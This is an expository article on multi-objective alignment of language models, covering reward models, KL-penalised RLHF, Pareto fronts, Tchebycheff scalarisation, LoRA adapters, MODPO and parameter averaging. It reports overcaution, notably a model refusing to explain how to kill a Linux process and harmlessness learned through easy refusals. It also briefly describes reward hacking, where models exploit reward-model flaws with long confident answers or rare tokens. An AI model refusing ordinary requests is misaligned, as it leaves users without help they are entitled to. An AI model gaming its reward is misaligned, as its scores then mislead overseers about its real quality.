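# Separate experts or one model: covering the trade-offs in multi-objective language-model alignment

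## Aligning one model to several objectives

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a language model to do well on several qualities that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, in a balance that can vary between users. It draws on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, and on multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices where no option is best on every count. Ordinary RLHF produces one model with a single balance, which the developer picks. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, point out that users' priorities vary across applications and may change after deployment. To offer many balances, a developer can train separate parameters for each one, or train one set of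 parameters that adjusts on request.

### Reward models and RLHF

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. These examples give the model something to imitate but don't show which of two plausible responses is worse, so developers also ask people to compare responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants to know how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other suggests saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. Annotators mark the polite response as better, and developers add the pair to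 the training data.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it gives to the recorded human choices. Under this rule, a one-point lead means that people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A 3 from a helpfulness model and a 3 from a harmlessness model are therefore not comparable, which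 is a problem when the scores are added together. Some qualities can be scored without a learned model. For maths problems, Karouzos and Aletras use a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. In practice, an objective is the score that one reward model or one such program returns.

Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's scores. The model, which this literature calls a policy and writes as π, generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats with new responses. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

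The trouble is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the places where the approximation fails. Lambert describes models that drift into long, confident answers which are no more helpful, or that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to like them. The score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

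maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The averages are over responses that the new policy generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new policy often produces text that the old one gave very low probability. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the old model. If the reward is fixed, the best policy has a closed form, which Zeng and colleagues derive from economists' models of choice: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

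To illustrate the effect of β, suppose the starting model gives response P a probability of 0.9 and response Q a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy produces Q about 23% of the time. With β = 0.2, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use in their experiments in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, it produces Q about 94% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty as of 2026.

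### Objectives that conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard pair of objectives because early work collected data on them separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the more useful of two responses. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful text and chose the safer response. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that a model trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than one trained only on the helpfulness data.

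A model can also be too cautious. Lambert reproduces a well-known exchange from 2023 in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model declined to help harm a process "or any other living being". He attributes such refusals to data guidelines and deployment settings as much as to RLHF, and says they have become less prominent since. Safety and helpfulness still conflict, however. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes them as often anti-correlated, and *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that aggressively optimising one often makes the other substantially worse.

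Lee and colleagues asked one trained model which animals a person can hunt for fun, varying the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and more. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The researchers found little trade-off, however, between a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the original post. The reward models for these two objectives scored responses almost independently.

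A weighting is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to 1. Papers usually call it a preference or a preference vector. If helpfulness is listed first, (0.8, 0.2) means helpfulness counts four times as much as harmlessness. The weighting space is the set of all weightings, which papers call the simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle in which each corner puts all the weight on one objective. Since the space is continuous, experimenters test a grid of weightings. For two-objective problems, Lee and colleagues and Karouzos and Aletras both vary the weights in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven weightings.

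### Dominance, the Pareto front and the weighted sum

Let J_i(π) be the average score of policy π on objective i, over many prompts and responses. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score combinations that no other achievable combination dominates. At any point on the front, improving the score on one objective requires lowering the score on another.

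The commonest way to choose a point on the front is to turn the objectives into one number with a weighted sum:

J_w(π) = Σ w_i J_i(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + …

The table lists four invented policies with scores out of 10 on scales already made comparable. The last three columns give J_w at three weightings.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | J_w at (0.8, 0.2) | J_w at (0.5, 0.5) | J_w at (0.2, 0.8) |
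|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Policy A scores highest at (0.8, 0.2), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0.2, 0.8). Policy D never scores highest, because B dominates it. If these four were the only achievable policies, the front would consist of A, B and C. Policy B is the best choice when the weight on helpfulness is between one third and about 0.71, so a developer who ships only B gives users in that range the best of the four policies. Multi-objective alignment is an attempt to recover what other users lose, such as 0.6 points compared with A for a user at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.8 points compared with C for a user at (0.2, 0.8).

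When every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum must lie on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This is not guaranteed when a weight is zero. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, two equally helpful policies have the same sum even if one is much safer. A weighted sum can also miss points where the front bends inwards, which is one reason to use other scalarisations (rules for turning several scores into one number).

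Comparing two methods means comparing whole sets of points, usually by hypervolume, which is the area of score combinations that a method's results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With three objectives it is a volume. If the reference point is (0, 0), policy A covers a rectangle of 9 × 2 = 18 and policy B covers one of 7 × 7 = 49. The rectangles overlap in an area of 7 × 2 = 14, so the hypervolume of the two together is 18 + 49 − 14 = 53. Adding C brings it to 59, and adding D changes nothing. A larger hypervolume is better, though it depends on the reference point and has other weaknesses. The average weighted score, which Lee and colleagues call the inner product, is the mean of J_w over a grid of weightings, with each J_w computed from the responses the method gives when asked for that weighting.

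### Adapters

Separate parameters for each weighting would be hopelessly expensive if each set were a full copy of a large model. Most of the experts in this literature (an expert is a set of parameters trained or built for one particular weighting, often a single objective) are therefore adapters. The technique comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights, W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

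W = W₀ + BA

For a layer that takes d_in numbers and returns d_out, W₀ is a d_out × d_in matrix, A is r × d_in, and B is d_out × r. The rank r is much smaller than either d_in or d_out. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but the developer trains and stores only r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, for example, W₀ has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 64, which Lee and colleagues use, the adapter has 64 × 8,192 = 524,288, or about 3% as many. Eleven full copies of the layer, one for each weighting on the usual grid, would take about 185 million parameters, while one frozen copy with eleven adapters would take about 22.5 million. The savings grow with the size of the model and shrink as the rank increases. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports reducing the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times.

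Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, a developer can add BA into W₀ after training, and the model then runs without extra overhead. Adapters are also easy to mix. With one adapter for each objective, W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ gives a model for the weighting (w₁, w₂) without further training, though not necessarily a good one.

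### The question and four answers

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for training and storage, and users whose weightings of the objectives span the full range. Should the developer divide the model parameters among the weightings or share them across all weightings?

The case for a single model is that much of what makes a response good, such as correct facts and clear sentences, is presumably the same at every weighting, and separate experts would each have to learn it. The case for separate experts is that changes that help at one weighting can hurt at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that a single model can excel at only a limited set of weightings, and that a model trained uniformly across all weightings often does worse at, for example, (0.5, 0.5) than an expert trained for that weighting.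 In contrast, Lee and colleagues report that their own method produces one shared model that matches or exceeds policies trained separately for each weighting.

Researchers have tried four main approaches. The most direct is to train a separate policy for each weighting of the objectives. Fixing a weighting turns the task into an ordinary problem with a single score (a subproblem), and the developer trains a policy on each subproblem from start to finish. These policies often serve as the reference for what is achievable, but the number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of weightings.

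Training a few experts, perhaps only one for each objective, and combining them afterwards takes less compute. To serve a weighting in between, the developer can merge the experts' parameters into one set or add a router, a small network that sets how strongly each expert's adapter acts on a given input. The training compute then depends on the number of objectives instead of the number of weightings.

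The opposite extreme is to train one conditioned model on many weightings of the objectives and give it the desired weighting as an input, which can be a line of text at the start of the prompt. For example, Lee and colleagues put "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. The model uses all its parameters for every weighting and has to learn what the numbers mean.

The last approach keeps separate adapters but trains them together. Karouzos and Aletras's LambdaMix has one adapter for each objective. During training, a single weighting sets both the mixture of adapters that generates the responses and how much each objective counts when the algorithm updates the adapters. Every adapter with a non-zero share in the mixture learns from the combined score, so the "helpfulness" adapter also learns from harmlessness.

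## One policy for each weighting

Training a separate policy for each weighting is the oldest of the four approaches. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, 2024) describes decomposition into subproblems as the mainstream approach in classical mathematical programming. Zhang and Li (2007), in *MOEA/D*, turned decomposition into an algorithm that the survey uses as the representative of its field.

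The main argument for training a separate policy for each weighting is that each subproblem is easy to understand. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve one, so multi-objective work benefits directly from progress on single-objective problems, as Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) note in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*. Each policy uses all its parameters for one weighting, so training it can't damage performance at another. The training runs can also happen in parallel.

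### How MOEA/D works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new candidates by combining and altering old ones, and keeps the better ones. With several objectives, it is often unclear which of two candidates is better. If an engineer wants a bridge that is both light and strong, neither the lightest design nor the strongest one dominates the other. MOEA/D settles this by giving each member of the population its own weighting to be judged by. It works as follows:

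1. Spread a fixed number of weightings evenly over the weighting space. For each one, find the T closest weightings, which are its neighbours.
2. Create one starting solution for each weighting, and record the best value found so far on each objective.
3. Take each weighting in turn. Pick two of its neighbours at random, combine their current solutions into a new one, and repair the result if it breaks a constraint.
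4. Score the new solution on every neighbour's subproblem. Wherever it does better than the neighbour's current solution, it takes that solution's place.
5. Keep an archive of the solutions that no other solution found so far dominates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 connect what would otherwise be separate searches. A small change in the weighting changes a solution's score only slightly, so a good solution at (0.5, 0.5) is probably close to a good one at (0.6, 0.4). If T is too small, the two parents are nearly identical and the search explores little, but if T is too large, both parents may be poor solutions to the current subproblem. In experiments on knapsack problems and continuous test problems, Zhang and Li found that MOEA/D matched or outperformed two leading evolutionary algorithms, with less computation per generation.

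One of those rivals, MOGLS, drew a new random weighting at every iteration and so tried to optimise for all possible weightings. Zhang and Li objected that a decision-maker needs only a limited number of well-spread solutions, and that aiming for every weighting could waste limited computation. This was an early version of the disagreement over whether to use separate experts or a conditioned model, although MOGLS had no network that could take the weighting as an input.

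### What carries over to language models

The direct equivalent for language models is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). The developer trains one reward model for each objective and picks a set of weightings. For each weighting w, the developer then runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards:

maximise E[Σ w_i r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each run optimises the ordinary RLHF objective with a combined reward and produces one policy. The method keeps MOEA/D's evenly spread weightings and single-score subproblems, but mostly drops the sharing between neighbours. It keeps the archive only in a weak form, since experimenters sometimes save many checkpoints and plot only the ones on the front.

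*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes MORLHF as a plain loop over weightings, with no exchange between the runs. Felten and colleagues call this the "vanilla outer loop" and treat it as the naive baseline that later methods improve on. The lack of exchange is odd, given where MORLHF comes from. Lee and colleagues trace it to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-objective Optimization* (2019), in which Li, Zhang and Wang worked on a travelling-salesman problem, where a salesman must visit every city once, with several objectives to minimize. They trained a network for the weighting (1, 0) from a random start, used its parameters as the starting point for (0.9, 0.1), and continued in this way to (0, 1). Without this transfer, they wrote, training all the networks would take a tremendous amount of time. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*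 (2016) had already tried two versions of the idea, reusing either all of a network's parameters or all but the last layer.

There are two plausible reasons for dropping the exchange. Every run starts from the same fine-tuned model, which can already write fluent answers, rather than from random parameters. The KL penalty keeps each policy fairly close to that model, so the policies have much in common even without the exchange. Passing parameters along a chain would also force the developer to train the policies one after another.

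Transfer also helps less as objectives are added. *Meta-Learning-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2021) points out that any two subproblems can then be far apart, so transferring from a "neighbour" may help little. Step 3 of MOEA/D also has no obvious counterpart for neural networks trained independently. Parts of two bridge designs can be swapped, but Felten and colleagues note that policies with very different parameters can perform almost identically, so two policies with similar scores may not combine well.

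### Weighted sums and Tchebycheff scalarisation

MOEA/D works with any scalarisation, and the choice affects which points on the Pareto front it can reach. Suppose a developer can choose only among three policies, F, G and H, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But no weighted sum selects H. With weights w₁ and 1 − w₁, H always scores 0.4, while F scores w₁ and G scores 1 − w₁, at least one of which is 0.5 or more.

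Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point z, whose coordinates are at least as high as the best achievable score on each objective. It then looks only at the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise max_i w_i (z_i − J_i(π)).

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the results are:

| Policy | Scores | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
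|---|---|---|---|
| F | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Tchebycheff selects H when w₁ is between 0.375 and 0.625, and F or G outside that range. The weights also mean something different under Tchebycheff, where (0.8, 0.2) usually leads to a policy whose shortfall in helpfulness is a quarter of its shortfall in harmlessness.

Tchebycheff scalarization has two practical difficulties. First, the developer has to know the ideal point. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), who trained one model across all weightings in *Panacea*, found Tchebycheff less suitable for RLHF because the maximum reward can be hard to determine. Second, the function isn't smooth. Only the worst objective affects the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) at any moment, so the gradient jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. This is a problem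 for neural networks, which are trained with gradients, but it wasn't for MOEA/D, which doesn't use them.

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

minimise μ · log Σ exp(w_i (z_i − J_i(π)) / μ).

A smaller constant μ brings this closer to the true maximum, while too large a μ brings back the weakness of the weighted sum. With μ = 0.1 in the example above, H scores about 0.37 and the other two about 0.50, so H still wins. With μ = 1, H scores 0.99 and the others 0.97, so H loses again.

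Smoothing can also break ties. With equal weights, ordinary Tchebycheff scores (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) the same because their largest shortfall is the same, although the second policy dominates the first. The smooth version ranks the second higher because every objective contributes to the total. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, smooth Tchebycheff can find every Pareto-optimal policy in multi-objective reinforcement learning while excluding ties of this kind. Li and colleagues, whose hierarchical experts follow the decomposition approach, train their routers with Tchebycheff scalarisation to reach parts of the front that a weighted sum would miss.

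### Does the weighted sum really miss anything?

In the example with F, G and H, a developer doesn't need Tchebycheff to find H. They can flip a coin for each prompt to choose whether F or G answers. The average score is then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates H, so H is no longer on the front.

Zhong and colleagues make this into a general argument. Take any two policies π_a and π_b, and let π′ answer with π_a with probability α and with π_b otherwise. Its average scores are

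J(π′) = α J(π_a) + (1 − α) J(π_b).

So for any two achievable points, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too. A set with this property is convex, and its outer edge can't bend inwards. Every Pareto-optimal point lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a weighting at which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than that point. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore reach every point on the front.

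However, training won't necessarily find a policy just because a weighted sum can reach it. At (0.5, 0.5), F, G and all their mixtures have the same weighted sum, so training could end at any of them. The KL penalty helps because it favours policies that stay spread out. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with the scores of F, G and H, the starting model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the first two responses about 42% each and the third about 16%. It scores about 0.48 on both objectives, so the penalised weighted sum has found a mixture that dominates H without a coin flip.

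The argument also holds only if averages are all that matter. If F answers a dangerous request with full instructions and G refuses, a policy that helps half of the people who ask and refuses the other half has a balanced average, but nobody receives a balanced answer. Felten and colleagues distinguish between applying the scalarisation to the average scores and applying it to each outcome before averaging. The two are equivalent for a weighted sum but not for Tchebycheff. If every response from H scores (0.4, 0.4), its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 each time, while the coin flip's is 0.5 each time, whichever policy answers. Felten and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome in critical applications such as cancer detection, and scoring averages where the decision repeats many times, as with investments. Zhong and colleagues' version of Tchebycheff for RLHF applies the maximum to each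 response, so mixing F and G would not help there.

Zhong and colleagues make a third assumption, that the language model can represent every possible probability distribution over responses, including all the mixtures. They consider this easy to satisfy because language models are so expressive. But a network has a fixed number of parameters, and in their experiments they freeze most of these and train only a low-rank adapter. To imitate the coin flip, one network has to contain both F and G and follow one of them from the first few words to the end of the response. Averaging the parameters of F and G does not generally produce this behaviour. A developer who has stored F and G separately can flip the coin directly, so the assumption is easier to meet with separate policies than with one.

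*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear network in which several prediction tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its optimum at once. If it has fewer, improving one task can worsen another. With three tasks and a single hidden unit, the achievable scores form four curved surfaces that cross each other, and the most balanced Pareto-optimal point lies in a valley where three of them meet, so no weighted sum selects it. The paper again proposes randomisation as the remedy, using a mixture of several networks. The proofs show that convexity depends on what the network can represent, and that the balanced points may be the first that weighted sums miss. They cover only linear networks that predict numbers, so they don't show that a large language model has such valleys.

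### Even weightings, uneven points

Even when the front is convex, evenly spaced weightings don't produce evenly spaced policies, as *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains. Optimizing a weighted sum selects the point where the slope of the front matches the ratio of the weights. A small change in the weights therefore moves the solution a long way where the front is nearly straight, while many different weightings lead to almost the same point at a sharp bend or an end of the front.

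On one example front, the second score equals 1 minus the square of the first. Raising the weight on the first objective from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives first scores of 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.21, 0.33, 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The last four of the eleven training runs produce the same policy, and there is a large gap between 0.50 and 0.75.

Differences in scale between the reward models make this worse. Doubling every score from the second reward model gives a weighting of (0.5, 0.5) the effect of (⅓, ⅔). Zhong and colleagues found that scores from reward models they had trained differed by a factor of five from those of an openly available one, so they rescaled their own to match. Zhang and Li had already added normalisation to MOEA/D for this reason. Other evolutionary methods adjust the weightings during the search to place new subproblems in the gaps. This is hard in MORLHF because each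 new weighting requires another full training run.

### MODPO

Zhou and colleagues kept one policy for each weighting but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. The log-ratio h(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model did. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then r(x, y) = β h(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(β[h(y₁) − h(y₂)]), and training adjusts the policy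 until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

With two objectives, the closed form gives w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = β h plus a term for the prompt. Suppose r₁ is helpfulness and the developer has pairs in which people chose the more helpful response, y₊, over the other, y₋. Solving for r₁ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the MODPO loss for each pair:

−log σ( (β/w₁)[h(y₊) − h(y₋)] − (w₂/w₁)[r₂(x, y₊) − r₂(x, y₋)] ).

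The second part, the margin, comes from a margin reward model that the developer trains beforehand on the other objective, here harmlessness. The margin sets how much of the gap in helpfulness the policy should give up for safety. With more than two objectives, it is the sum of the weighted differences for all the others.

Suppose the weights are equal, and the first of two responses scores one point higher on helpfulness. If the margin reward model gives both responses the same harmlessness score, the margin is zero and the policy learns to favour the first response. If the model instead scores the first response two points lower on harmlessness, the combined reward favours the second by half a point (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5). The loss is then lowest when β[h(y₊) − h(y₋)] = −0.5. The policy shifts towards the response that people found less helpful, even though it trains on helpfulness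 data.

The developer trains the margin reward models once and reuses them for every weighting, but each weighting still needs its own language model. MODPO and MORLHF have the same best policy at each weighting in theory, but the policies they produce can differ because MODPO learns from a fixed set of pairs while MORLHF generates new responses as it trains.

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with MORLHF in 2023. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained policies at six weightings. They used two existing reward models in place of human judges, so they could score the results by the same standard that had produced the training data. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can become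 harmless just by refusing, which is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. On long answers to factual questions, MODPO did consistently better. It took about a third of MORLHF's computing time per model on both tasks.

MODPO also outperformed two variants of DPO that need less compute on the safety task. One merged the parameters of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, and the other trained a single model on both datasets with a weighted loss. The experiments used automatic evaluators instead of people and mostly covered two objectives, so they provide little evidence about larger problems. But they show that a MORLHF run can fall short of the best achievable result for its own weighting, which matters because later papers often use MORLHF as an upper bound.

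### Populations of policies in reinforcement learning

Outside language models, some researchers still prefer a set of policies to a single conditioned one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. First, the weighting space grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and a conditioned network has to perform well at all of them across a large range of situations. Second, weightings that share a network interfere with each other, which makes learning unstable and performance uneven.

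The first reason counts at least as strongly against training a policy for every weighting. C-MORL avoids this by training only a few policies from scratch and then training the rest from those. It starts with a few fixed weightings, such as the six from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. It then finds the policies with the most empty space around them on the front. From each of these, it trains new policies that improve one objective while keeping the others above a set fraction, such as 90%, of their previous scores. This puts new policies where the gaps are, which evenly spaced weightings can't guarantee. When a user supplies a weighting, C-MORL picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. This requires no further training, and a stored policy can serve weightings that weren't used to train it.

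Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten control problems, including simulated robots and building heating. It had the largest hypervolume on all ten and the highest average weighted score on nine. But the results only partly support the argument about scale. On the building problem with nine objectives, three of the rival methods exceeded the 100-hour limit. The two rivals that finished, CAPQL and Q-Pensieve, both use conditioned policies, and Q-Pensieve's average weighted score was within about 1% of C-MORL's. On a simulated humanoid, one of the most complex robots in the set, CAPQL came second with a hypervolume of 3.30 against 3.43, well ahead of the rest. Conditioning did much worse on a two-objective task with a four-legged robot, where CAPQL reached a hypervolume of 1.11 and Q-Pensieve 2.55, against 3.13 for C-MORL.

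In another experiment, they held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of starting policies. On a hopping robot, the hypervolume was 1.38 with three policies, 1.39 with six and 1.32 with eleven. Doubling the training for six policies raised it to 1.45. More policies cover more of the front, but each one gets less training, and with eleven the reduced training outweighed the wider coverage.

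It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The robot policies are small networks that learn from scratch, so storing many of them takes little memory and they have little in common. A language model already has most of its abilities before alignment begins, and a weighting adds only a few words to a prompt it can already process. Conditioning should therefore be easier for language models, while extra copies take far more memory. Interference is harder to rule out, since a request for full help and a request for maximum caution can still require opposite changes to the same parameters.

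## One expert for each objective, combined afterwards

A developer who wants policies for eleven weightings of two objectives may not need eleven training runs. If a good policy for (0.5, 0.5) lies roughly halfway between one trained only for helpfulness and one trained only for harmlessness, the developer can train just those two experts and combine them to produce the rest of the front. Each expert trains on a single reward, so the objectives can't interfere with each other during training. However, the combinations may perform worse than policies trained for the weightings in between.

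### Averaging parameters

The simplest way to combine experts is to average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one fine-tuned model and train a copy of it on each reward with reinforcement learning, keeping all other settings the same. This produces parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The model for a given user is

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

with non-negative coefficients λ that sum to 1. The developer can set the coefficients equal to the user's weighting, or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best. Either way, the result is one model of the usual size, which costs no more to run than a single expert.

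Language models are highly non-linear, so averaging two good sets of parameters could produce a model that writes nonsense. Averaging does fail for networks trained separately from scratch, partly because a network can store the same behaviour in many ways. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example from attention layers, which multiply two matrices. Flipping the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zeros. Experts that start from the same model and stay close to it are unlikely to have such mismatches.

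Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity, which says that for every objective k and every choice of coefficients,

J_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁J_k(θ₁) + λ₂J_k(θ₂).

If the helpfulness expert scores 9 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 3, their midpoint must score at least 6. This is a fairly weak requirement, since flipping a coin to decide which expert answers would also average 6. The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is much stronger. It requires that, for every Pareto-optimal combination of scores, some average of the experts achieves it. Nobody knows a language model's true Pareto front, so in practice the test is whether the averages match policies trained separately for each weighting.

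Both hypotheses hold in a simplified case. Near its best parameters, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl. Suppose each bowl is equally steep in every direction:

J_i(θ) = J_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²,

where η_i is the steepness. The best parameters for the weighting (w₁, w₂) are then

θ* = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂).

This is an average of the two experts, so averaging can reach the optimum at every weighting. But the right coefficients equal the user's weighting only if the bowls are equally steep. If the second bowl is four times as steep as the first, a user who weights the objectives equally needs coefficients of 0.2 for the first expert and 0.8 for the second.

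When the steepness differs between directions, each parameter may need its own coefficient, and a single average is only approximately optimal. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. Suppose also that switching to the other expert costs the same amount, Δ, on either objective. For equal weights, the bound that Rame and colleagues derive then simplifies to a shortfall of at most

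Δ (M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²).

This is about 3% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. Averaging should therefore work best when the rewards depend on the parameters in similar ways, which is less likely when the rewards conflict.

The original evidence dates from 2023 and comes from LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. On two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues compared the averages with policies trained separately at a range of weightings. They measured hypervolume the other way round, as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. The averages needed only two training runs and nearly matched the separate policies, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

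The other text tasks are weaker evidence. There the researchers trained only one policy for comparison, on the mean of the two rewards, and the averages' scores passed through or near that policy's scores. On several of these tasks, both reward models also measured general answer quality, so the rewards conflicted little. Where the rewards conflicted more, the method did worse. In image captioning, policies trained on weighted rewards beat the averages when one of the metrics was METEOR, which was at odds with the others. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that fully antagonistic rewards are likely to give less favourable results.

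Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to tastes that users state in words. They trained six policies, two opposite ones for each of three qualities: expertise, amount of detail and style. Merging one policy from each pair gives eight combinations, such as a short, friendly answer for a schoolchild. They mainly compared the merged policies with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences in its prompt. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 favoured the merged policies in 53% of comparisons, but human judges favoured the single model in 56%. Merging was easier to extend, however. To add two new styles, they trained two more policies but had to retrain the single model on sixteen combinations.

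### Multiplying predictions

In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also tried mixing the experts' predictions instead of their parameters. This worked better, but both experts had to run for every caption. Shi and colleagues propose multi-objective decoding (MOD), which also requires running every expert but has a firmer theoretical basis.

The derivation starts from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty. An expert trained perfectly on the reward r_i has the distribution

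π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β),

which is the starting model's distribution tilted towards responses that score well. The best policy for the weighting w tilts the same distribution by the weighted sum of the rewards:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(x, y)/β).

The developer doesn't need the reward models to compute this, because the experts already contain the information. Rearranging the formula for an expert shows that exp(r_i/β) is proportional to π_i/π_ref. Substituting this into the formula for π_w gives

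π_w ∝ π_ref · Π (π_i/π_ref)^(w_i) = Π π_i^(w_i).

The starting model cancels out because the weights sum to 1. The best policy is therefore the product of the experts' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The experts must share a starting model and a value of β.

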